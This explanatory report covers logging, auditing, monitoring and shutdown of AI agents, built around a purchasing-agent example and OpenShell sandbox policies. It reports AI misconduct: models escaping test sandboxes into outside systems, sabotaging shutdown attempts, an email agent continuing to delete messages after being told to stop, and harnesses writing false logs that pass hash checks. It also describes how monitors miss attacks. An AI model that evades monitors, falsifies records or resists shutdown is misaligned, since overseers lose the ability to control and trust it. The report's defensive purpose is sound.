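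Computing a hash requires no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the log can edit an old entry and recompute every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. Signing each entry stops anyone who lacks the signing key, but the log's operator has it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when logs are kept within the operator's own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The operator can address this by regularly sending the latest hash to a system it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. It can then rewrite undetected only the entries added since it last sent a hash.

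Signatures also provide the non-repudiation that is missing when an agent logs in as an employee. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, a design for distributed systems in which every machine signs its messages and others check the signed logs. The logs can then tie a detected fault to the machine that caused it and disprove a false accusation against a machine that behaved correctly. If the purchasing agent signs a request for $8,400 and the payment system pays $84,000, the signed request shows that the agent didn't cause the overpayment, though it doesn't show that the head of purchasing wanted the payment.

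Checking and recording an agent's tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a policy and writes signed, hash-chained records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

### Merkle trees

To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, the company has to supply something for every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are L₁ to L₄, the root is

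R = H( H(L₁ ‖ L₂) ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄) )

Suppose an auditor already has R and wants to verify the third entry. The company supplies the entry, along with L₄ and the combined hash of the first pair. The auditor hashes the entry to get L₃, combines it with L₄, combines the result with the hash of the first pair, and compares the answer with R. An altered entry would give a different root.

The proof needs one hash per level, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. A tree with a million entries (about 2²⁰) has 20 levels, so its proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. A similarly short proof can show that a new root covers everything an older root covered. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses both kinds of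 proof. Auditors can also compare their roots to find out whether the company has shown them different versions of its log.

A Merkle tree is no harder to rewrite than a chain if nobody outside has the root:

| What happens to the log | Hash chain with no outside copy | Chain or tree whose latest hash is held outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders old entries | Detected, unless they recompute the later hashes | Detected |
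| Someone deletes the newest entries | Missed | Detected, if the outside hash covers them |
| Someone rewrites the whole log | Missed | Detected |
| The software never records an action | Missed | Missed |
| The software records something false | Missed | Missed |

### An intact log can be incomplete or false

The last two rows show the most serious weakness of tamper-evident logs, which some designers openly accept. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines encrypted entries, Merkle trees and a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

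Zhao proves that better cryptography for the log itself would not help. Two different versions of March could produce identical logs. In the first, the agent makes two payments, both properly approved, and records them. In the second, it also makes a third payment without approval and leaves it out of the log. Every hash and signature is valid in both. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both versions, so it can never safely conclude that every payment had approval.

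Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a coding harness. They gave aider a hash chain over its own record and then made it write a false record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason and a similar one, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the runtime itself, and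 the other thirteen had no such log.

### Comparing the log with a second record

An auditor needs a record that the agent did not write. Every payment passes through the payment system, so its log can be used to check the agent's. The company should compare the two logs. A payment with no matching entry in the agent's log means that the log is incomplete or that something else used the account. An entry with no matching payment means that the payment failed or the entry is false.

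Zhao works through a similar comparison with invented records. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway confirms delivery. But the authorization server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval. If the policy requires approval through the server, this email disproves the firm's claim. For a second email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the right verdict is "undecidable". It would be a mistake to report a violation just because the surviving records contain no approval.

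In another case, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four. Nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. If the agent had its own identity, the gateway's log could have shown which of them sent it.

To prove a claim about everything an agent did in a period, a company needs evidence about every action, though a single exception can disprove it. The company should decide in advance what it is claiming and which records would prove or disprove it. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act, which will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, doesn't specify either.

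Dai and colleagues measured how well a second record reveals alterations. Their sandbox kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Software then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before collecting any records. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. That number fell to one only after the researchers had seen the records and added exemptions.

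They also tested whether a model that knew the rules could insert false text. It never succeeded with new text, but all 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record got through. Letting each genuine sentence match only once fixed this. The equivalent fraud in a payment log would be to list one real approval twice, so it makes sense to give every approval a unique number.

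The second record also has to be made close to the action. In 14 runs, the researchers changed the output of any failing test to a pass before the harness sent it to the model, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result as the harness's record. The separate log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the purchasing agent, the payment system's log should therefore count as better evidence of a payment than anything the harness told the model. All these experiments involved short coding tasks, and nobody has shown the same detection rates for business agents.

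### Reconstructing what happened

Even an unverified log is useful. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to identify the fault that a coding agent had been working on. The models succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs when given the harness's record, and in 17% or less when given only the final code. They were much worse at judging whether the record was genuine. The best model at this flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. A majority vote of three human readers flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

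Investigators will often have only part of the record, especially when a task crosses several organisations. Tallam's architecture aims to let them work out the limits of what an agent could have done. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, software reconstructed the possible actions from incomplete sets of records and never excluded an action the agent had taken. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a reconstruction that included every conceivable action would also pass. A useful test would measure how much the surviving records narrow the possibilities, but Tallam reports no such figure. Tallam's definition requires the range of possibilities to narrow as evidence arrives, yet the reported result is that the reconstruction never shrank, so it isn't clear what that part of the test established.

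Nian and colleagues describe another method, which needs no log. It adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, which someone with the key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identities, it scored 22% to 24% on a measure of correct attribution, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The pattern might help show which agent wrote a misleading supplier report, but it can't show whether a payment followed the rules.

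### What a model's reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may include it. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a new bank account after writing, "The account matches the supplier's file." The investigator can check the tool calls to see whether the agent opened the file and what the file contained, but will find it much harder to establish that the agent made the payment for the reason it wrote.

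The model generates its reasoning as text, just like its answer, and that text may omit some of what influenced the action. Hidden text in the invoice could have changed the model's choice without appearing in the reasoning. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which is based on a forensic analysis of the agent OpenClaw, warns that such traces reveal only part of a model's reasoning. It adds that models are not deterministic, so even a perfect copy of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation.

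The harness could also have altered the text. When Dai and colleagues asked a model to describe the 14 runs that contained an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words.

Written reasoning is still a good source of leads. If it mentions an urgent request from the supplier, the investigator knows to look for one. The investigator can better test the cause by rerunning the stored inputs many times, with and without the suspicious passage, and comparing how often the agent makes the payment. The company can do this only if it kept the complete inputs and can still use the same model version.

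### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Complete inputs are also the most sensitive part of the log. They may contain employees' messages, suppliers' prices, bank details and the company's own instructions to the agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording messages and instructions optional, and include a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. Wang recommends deciding, before turning this recording on, what to capture, what to filter, how long to keep the data and who may read it.

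For the purchasing agent, it seems reasonable to keep the short entries for as long as the company keeps its financial records and to delete most full inputs much sooner, except when someone disputes a payment. Some frauds are discovered only after a year or more, when the inputs needed to investigate them may be gone. The company could keep the inputs for longer when the agent deals with new suppliers or changed bank details.

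Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. Tallam suggests keeping the hashes needed to verify the remaining entries, or accepting that nobody can verify entries from before a certain date. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries and lets the company disclose them one at a time. If each entry had its own key, the company could also destroy that key to make the entry unreadable without breaking the chain.

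Hashes alone don't hide short pieces of data. If an entry contained only an amount, an outsider could hash every likely amount until one matched. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. A Merkle tree then lets the company prove one supplier's payment to an auditor without revealing what it pays the others.

Storage is a smaller problem. In Dai and colleagues' third set of runs, the ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, although the way they stored it made it 2.78 times their size. Full inputs take more space because the harness resends the whole context every turn, but the company can save each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash.

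*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes, as a compromise on secrecy, that incident reports include redacted logs and that investigators can obtain fuller ones if the case merits it. This works better if the company has already given an outsider a hash of the full log, because investigators can then confirm that the company hasn't changed the log since.

### Who should hold the log

Several parties have part of the evidence about a payment, and each has a different reason to be trusted or doubted:

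| Holder | What its record can establish | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that runs the agent | Instructions, inputs, policy decisions and results | It can omit or rewrite entries that would embarrass it |
| The model's provider | The exact text sent to and from the model | It can't confirm that a payment took place |
| The supplier of the goods | The orders and money it received | It covers only its own dealings and may be a party to the dispute |
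| An outside timestamp or log service | That a particular version of the log existed by a certain time | It can't tell whether the entries are complete or true |

The provider's copy can be a strong check on the company. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 model calls in a set of runs, and every one matched their own ledger byte for byte. But this check works only if the provider stores the calls, and a company with confidential data may have asked it not to.

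More than one party needs to hold the records. The manufacturer should keep the detailed log, because it has the most information and the strongest claim to confidentiality, but the team that runs the purchasing agent should not control the payment system's log. The manufacturer can send the Merkle root to an outside service every day without revealing any entry. Zhao treats a record as independent if another team runs the system that writes it. That separation is enough to catch a faulty agent or a dishonest employee. But in a dispute with the manufacturer, the supplier should put more weight on its own bank records and the provider's copies, because the manufacturer's management controls both internal logs.

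## Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Suppose the payment system's log shows that the purchasing agent, which is still running, has approved nine invoices this morning for a supplier added to the company's files yesterday. To stop the agent properly, the company has to notice the problem, decide to act, halt the agent's processes, revoke its credentials, stop any sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and resolve its unfinished work. A stop button usually handles only one or two of these steps.

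### Noticing a problem and deciding to act

A fast stop mechanism helps only once a problem has been noticed. The first warning may come from a simple rule, such as an alarm when approvals for a new supplier pass a set total, or from an employee who notices something odd. AI companies also use models to monitor other models, but these monitors can miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch.

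Whoever notices a problem with an agent needs the authority to act, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, about seven weeks before the company began stopping the test runs. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant.

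OpenAI has since revised its response procedure, which it first described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

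The best part of this procedure is that when the teams are unsure, the run stops unless someone can show that it is safe. An engineer who needs proof of danger before stopping an expensive run may wait too long. People still have to pause the runs, although OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

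OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. An hour-long procedure would have been fast enough in that case. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from its own investigation, so the calculation is weaker evidence of how soon it would detect an unfamiliar problem. Forlini (2026) describes a known problem in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*: written reasoning can be misleading. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

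The manufacturer can use a stricter rule than OpenAI's because delaying a batch of invoices for an hour does it little harm. As soon as an alarm goes off, the payment system could hold all of the agent's approvals until the head of purchasing releases them.

### Halting the process

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her email. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the agent's context. The compressed version no longer contained her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages.

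The Open Legal Blog Archive recounts that Yue typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept deleting emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). She ran to the computer hosting the agent and killed the process by hand, but by then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

In the incident covered by the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the software probably treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation, although an AI-generated summary there describes the agent as ignoring her commands. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), published within days, describe an update that expanded the list of phrases the software treats as an order to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The software also began to accept punctuation after a phrase, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!".

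The longer list is an improvement, but it still depends on a frightened person typing a phrase the developers anticipated. The phrase must also be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" might not work. A stop control should go straight to the runtime, which can halt the process regardless of what the model is doing or what its context contains. Halting the harness prevents further actions, but tool calls it has already sent may still take effect.

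The head of purchasing therefore needs a button that works from a phone and reaches both the runtime and the payment system. The company should test it while the agent is under a realistic load, since Yue's weeks of testing on a smaller inbox did not reveal her problem.

### Revoking credentials

After a company stops an agent, anyone who has copied the agent's credentials can still use them until the company revokes them. Revocation also protects the company if it has missed a running copy of the agent.

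How quickly revocation works depends on how services check tokens. Many services verify a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but a service will accept a revoked token until it expires. Services can instead check every token with the server, but this adds a delay and blocks all requests if the server fails. They can also receive a list of revoked tokens, which takes effect as soon as it arrives. Companies that use neither server checks nor revocation lists have to rely on short-lived tokens.

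Even a five-minute token can give an agent lasting access if the agent can keep renewing it. The company has to cancel the grant that lets the agent obtain new tokens and delete the register entry that lets it obtain new certificates. The company should also close the agent's open connections, because services usually check a certificate only when a connection begins.

The quickest way to stop the purchasing agent is a rule in the payment system that refuses all its requests. The rule takes effect on the next request, even if the agent's token is valid for another hour. The company can then halt the agent's process and revoke its credentials. Revoking the credentials while the agent is still running would be riskier, because the agent would receive error messages and might look for another way to get access, perhaps with a password it had found in a file.

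All of this is much harder if the agent has been using the head of purchasing's login, because both would lose access.

Axios describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A company with forty agents can therefore deal with one bad invoice without stopping them all. MuleSoft, the Salesforce company that sells the product, claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

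A company can also set an agent's access to expire unless somebody renews it. Short-lived credentials already work this way. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed applying the same principle to hardware, with AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

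### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

When the company halts the purchasing agent, a supplier checker on another machine may carry on, and its separate token may keep working too.

The runtime needs a record of which agent started which so that it can find every sub-agent. It should first block the purchasing agent from starting any more, since a new one could otherwise appear during the shutdown. It can then follow the record down from the purchasing agent and halt each sub-agent. If they all run on one machine, the operating system can put them in a single group and halt them all at once. The runtime has to send a stop message to sub-agents on other machines, and that message can get lost. A safer design requires each sub-agent to renew its permission every minute through the runtime, which refuses if the parent has stopped. The supplier checker would then lose its access within a minute even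 if it never received a stop message.

Scheduled jobs are easier to forget because no agent is running when the company looks for one. The purchasing agent might have scheduled a payment for next month, queued an email to a supplier or, if it had access to a command line, set a script to run at midnight. The company can find these jobs by searching the payment system, the mail server and each machine's scheduler for the agent's identifier, but only if those systems recorded which agent created each job.

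Software may also restart work that somebody meant to stop. The *Release notes* (2026) for a September version of OpenClaw list a feature that resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is helpful after a power cut but could be dangerous after a deliberate stop, so the harness needs to record that a person cancelled the task and keep that record after a restart.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

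The company can make a rough estimate of how many actions an agent will take before the stop is complete. If the agent takes r actions per minute, and the other quantities are in minutes, the number of actions N is:

N = r × (detection + decision + propagation + remaining credential life)

Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every process and service. Remaining credential life is how long a copied or overlooked credential still works after that.

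Suppose the purchasing agent approves two invoices a minute on a busy day, each for up to $10,000. Detection takes ten minutes and propagation takes one. These figures are only illustrative:

| Decision | Remaining credential life | Approvals before the stop | Largest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 92 | $920,000 |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 34 | $340,000 |
| 1 minute | 60 minutes | 144 | $1,440,000 |
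| 1 minute | None | 24 | $240,000 |

In the first row, the calculation is 2 × (10 + 30 + 1 + 5) = 92. Deciding in one minute instead of thirty reduces the number of approvals by 63%. But a company that decides in one minute and issues hour-long credentials could see more approvals than one that decides in half an hour and issues five-minute credentials. Once the decision takes a minute, detection accounts for most of the remaining delay, so it is the next thing to improve.

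The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes that someone or something keeps using the credential at the same rate after the order goes out. If the company halts the only process that holds the credential, it can leave out the last term. However, the estimate excludes jobs that the agent scheduled earlier, and it doubles if two copies of the agent are misbehaving.

A spending cap can matter more than any of these times. If the payment system let the agent approve at most $50,000 in any 60 minutes, the slow company in the first row could lose no more than that, because its whole delay is 46 minutes.

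### Pausing, restricting, quarantining and terminating

Termination is only one of several ways to respond. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a range of responses for developers of advanced models, on the grounds that some dangers may emerge only after release. For the purchasing agent, the main choices would be:

| Response | What happens to the agent | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
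| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | It stops but keeps its context and can resume | An alarm may be false | Invoices wait, and the agent's information goes out of date |
| Restrict | It can read invoices but no longer approve them | The problem involves one tool or one supplier | It may do harm with the access it still has |
| Quarantine | It keeps its memory and files but loses contact with other systems | Someone may have hijacked it, and investigators need evidence | The isolation has to work |
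| Terminate | Its processes end and its access goes | Harm continues, or a milder response has failed | Unsaved evidence and half-finished work may be lost |

A company can change its response as it learns more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

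Stopping an agent abruptly can create new problems. Suppose the payment system accepts the approval for an $8,400 invoice, and the company terminates the agent before the harness records the result. When a new copy starts, it finds an invoice that still looks unpaid and approves it again. The payment system can prevent this by refusing a second payment for the same invoice number from the same supplier. An agent stopped halfway through updating a supplier's bank details could also leave the old account in one system and the new one in another.

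Stopping a payments agent for an hour or two is usually safe, but stopping an agent that controls a factory's cooling system may not be, because the equipment will keep heating up. Before launching such an agent, the company needs to decide who or what will take over, such as a person or a simple program that keeps the temperature within limits.

After the company stops an agent, someone has to review the agent's unfinished work. The company can cancel approvals that the payment system hasn't scheduled and hold scheduled payments until a person has checked them. If a payment has already gone out, the company has to ask the bank or the supplier to return the money. The reviewer needs the log and a copy of the agent's context. The runtime should save that copy before it ends the process, if doing so doesn't delay the stop.

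### The Berkeley profile and the CodeX criticism

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which extends NIST's general framework for AI risk to agents. According to PPC Land (2026), the profile, written by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four others, describes approaches designed for single models as inadequate for agents. It recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to prevent agents from bypassing either. It cites tests in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down.

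CodeX, Stanford Law School's centre for legal informatics, replied to the profile in *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*. The reply calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks, but argues that the profile's controls still suit a single model better than an agent that plans, delegates and uses tools.

CodeX argues that the profile's checkpoints, which call in a person after a set period of unsupervised work or a set number of calls to other software, may come after the agent has already made the important decisions. It would instead require approval before any sensitive action. This is right about payments, because a review after every hundred calls could come ninety calls after the money was sent. But the reply also claims that agents don't work in discrete steps that allow for checkpoints, which is mostly wrong for agents that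 act through tools. Software can intervene at each tool call, and CodeX's own approval gate relies on that. The profile also lists requests outside an agent's agreed scope as a trigger for human review, and a system can catch those before they take effect.

CodeX makes a stronger case about shutdown. An agent may have handed work to other agents, given them keys and started parallel tasks, yet the profile treats shutdown as if there were only one thing to stop. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," as Stanford Law School puts it. CodeX proposes several layers of control instead. The first limits the agent's speed, spending and reach before anything goes wrong. The kill switch saves the agent's state and writes to a log that nobody can alter. Another control then reverses the agent's changes and isolates it, and a fourth stops compromised instructions from spreading between agents.

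The layers are sensible and match the steps the purchasing agent would need. However, they come from the author's own catalogue of 48 controls, and the reply offers no evidence that they work in practice. Rollback is the most doubtful, since a company can restore a changed supplier file but can't undo an email the supplier has already read. CodeX also criticizes the profile for not explaining how a shutdown mechanism would still work if an agent tried to bypass it, but its reply does little to explain this either. The most practical answer is to put the mechanism in systems the agent has no permission to change.

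CodeX's last criticism is that the profile sets an agent's scope in advance, although the agent's needs change as it works. It recommends comparing each intended action with the approved ones in a trial run and blocking any mismatch. Someone still has to decide which actions the policy should approve, so the difficulty remains.

### Whether narrower permissions matter more

Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control company Teleport, argues in TechInformed that a company that relies on a kill switch has made a fundamental mistake, because a properly governed agent would never have permission to do serious damage and so wouldn't need one. His best example is PocketOS, where an agent wiped a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. No procedure that involves a person could have stopped it in time. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the backups, the company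 could at least have recovered.

Kontsevoy adds that a kill switch depends on knowing which agent did what, and that most organisations don't know. He would rely on policy checks in a trusted runtime instead.

Teleport sells products for this kind of control, but the argument is strong for actions that are fast and irreversible. It is weaker for damage that builds up through permitted actions. Each of the nine invoices from the new supplier may have been under $10,000 and matched the supplier's file. The company could later add a rule about new suppliers, but it would have needed to stop the agent first. Existing permissions can also become wrong, for example when the company learns that a criminal has taken over a supplier's email account.

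Barriers also fail. OpenAI meant to isolate the models that reached Hugging Face, and someone had to stop them once they got out. Kontsevoy's objection about identity also applies to his own solution, because a runtime can't apply the right permissions to an agent it can't identify.

The damage an agent does before it is stopped is roughly the number of actions it takes multiplied by the damage each one can do. Faster shutdown reduces only the number of actions, whereas narrower permissions can reduce both, through spending caps and limits on each action. A company with limited time should therefore start with permissions. It still needs a way to stop the agent, because its rules will not cover everything.

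### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require some developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill covers an AI system if its training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and would review the definitions every year. The rules would require companies to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and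 shut the system down.

The bill would also have the department consider requiring a graduated response, which could include slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. The department would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the provision more strongly, saying the bill would establish a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown.

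Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means sabotage of a lawful shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. After determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and challenge the order in court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

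The bill might not have covered the breach that preceded it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The exclusion is sensible because researchers need to provoke dangerous behaviour without causing a federal emergency each time. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and Congress could easily remove the doubt by covering any test that reaches someone else's systems.

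The manufacturer would have no duties under the bill, since it doesn't sell access to a large AI model. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require a means of stopping high-risk systems.) An order to shut down the model behind the purchasing agent could still affect the manufacturer. The agent would stop partway through its invoices, but its credentials, scheduled payments and open connections would stay in place. The manufacturer would need its own procedure for handling these, and people or a second model to process the invoices.

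In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

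## How agent runtimes implement the controls

Companies can get software that supplies some or all of the four controls, much of it free. The products differ most in where they put the checks. NVIDIA's August 2026 account of the agent stack applies its distinction between behavioural and infrastructure controls by dividing the software into two layers, under the rule "Above proposes; below decides." The upper layer contains the model, the harness and any program that coordinates several harnesses. The lower layer contains the runtime and the systems that carry out actions.

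The software below the line must assume that any request from above may come from a mistaken or hijacked agent. Warning signs, such as an unusual pattern of payments, can reduce an agent's authority but not increase it. For example, an alarm could cut the purchasing agent's limit from $10,000 to $1,000 for a day, but only the head of purchasing could raise it to $20,000, even after six months of flawless approvals.

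The runtime starts before the harness because the boundary must exist before the agent launches. NVIDIA would also confine the program that coordinates the harnesses, under a separate policy. Otherwise that program would be more powerful than any of the agents it starts, and attackers would target it first.

NVIDIA sketches four profiles that get stricter as the work gets riskier. A coding agent that uses disposable data gets a restricted network and no production credentials, and its session is recorded. The purchasing agent changes production systems, so it belongs two levels higher, where NVIDIA calls for access limited to the task, independent checks, and human approval of high-impact actions. The strictest profile is for models with reduced safeguards and for exercises in which people try to provoke attacks.

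These controls can still fail if the policy is wrong or the environment isn't set up as the company believes. In Anthropic's 2026 test incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems from an environment that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

### Launching the purchasing agent in OpenShell

In October, NVIDIA (2026) described its open-source runtime, OpenShell, as having four parts. The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies. Each sandbox isolates an agent and restricts its access to files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests and handles its credentials. The policy prover checks whether a policy permits more than the organisation intended.

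To run the purchasing agent, the company's developers write a policy file. This shortened version covers only the payment system:

```
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
network_policies:
  payments:
    endpoints:
      - host: payments.manufacturer.example
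        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /approvals
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/purchasing-agent
```

NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* defines these fields. The agent can read three system folders, write to two working folders, and open nothing else. The last part of the file lets one program send one type of request to the payment system. The full file would also cover the invoice mailbox, the purchase orders and the supplier database. OpenShell blocks any connection that the file doesn't list, so the file wouldn't need a rule to block the rest of the internet.

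NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the supervisor applies the restrictions in a fixed order when the gateway creates the sandbox. It first puts the new process on a private network whose only exit leads to OpenShell's proxy, because this step needs privileges that the later steps remove. It then switches the process to an account without administrator rights, applies the file restrictions through a Linux kernel feature called Landlock, and blocks system calls that could help a program escape the sandbox or spy on other programs. The harness then starts, and the model can receive its first invoice.

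The company can change the network rules while the agent is running. To change the file or process rules, it has to destroy the sandbox and create another.

### The payment request, step by step

The harness reaches the model through a special local address. OpenShell adds the model provider's key and forwards the request, so the key never enters the sandbox. The model replies with a request to approve the $8,400 invoice. The harness turns this into a web request to the payment system, with a placeholder for the payment token.

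The request arrives at the proxy, which handles it in this order:

1. It asks the operating system which program opened the connection, and compares the program's hash with the one it recorded on first use.
2. It looks for a rule that lets this program reach the payment system.
3. It decrypts the request and checks that the rule permits a POST to "/approvals".
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

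The hash check catches a program that someone replaces during the session, but not one that an attacker replaced before its first connection.

Keeping the token outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. If malicious text in an invoice causes the model to reveal its credentials, the model can reveal only the placeholder. The same text could still cause the model to send a bad approval, and the proxy would attach the real token to it.

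Software running on a cloud machine can often request the machine's login credentials from an internal address. OpenShell's proxy also blocks all connections to the range containing that address, even if a policy allows them.

This design works poorly with certificates. If the payment system requires the agent to prove that it holds its own private key, the company has to turn off decryption for that connection, so the proxy can't add a token or check the type of request. The private key would also have to be inside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent could copy it. A short-lived token that the proxy adds seems better for the purchasing agent, as long as no other agent uses the same token.

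OpenShell doesn't solve agent identity by itself. Its gateway can tell sandboxes apart, but the payment system receives only the token the proxy supplies, so each copy of the agent needs its own token. Red Hat, which runs OpenShell on its own platform, says every agent there has a cryptographic identity. A company that installs OpenShell without such a platform would need its own service to issue identities, such as SPIRE.

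### The $10,000 limit doesn't fit in the file

The rule above permits a POST to "/approvals", but it can't distinguish an approval for $8,400 from one for $84,000. In the policy format NVIDIA documented in May 2026, rules for ordinary web requests can refer to the method, the path and the URL parameters. The amount would normally be in the request body, which these rules don't examine.

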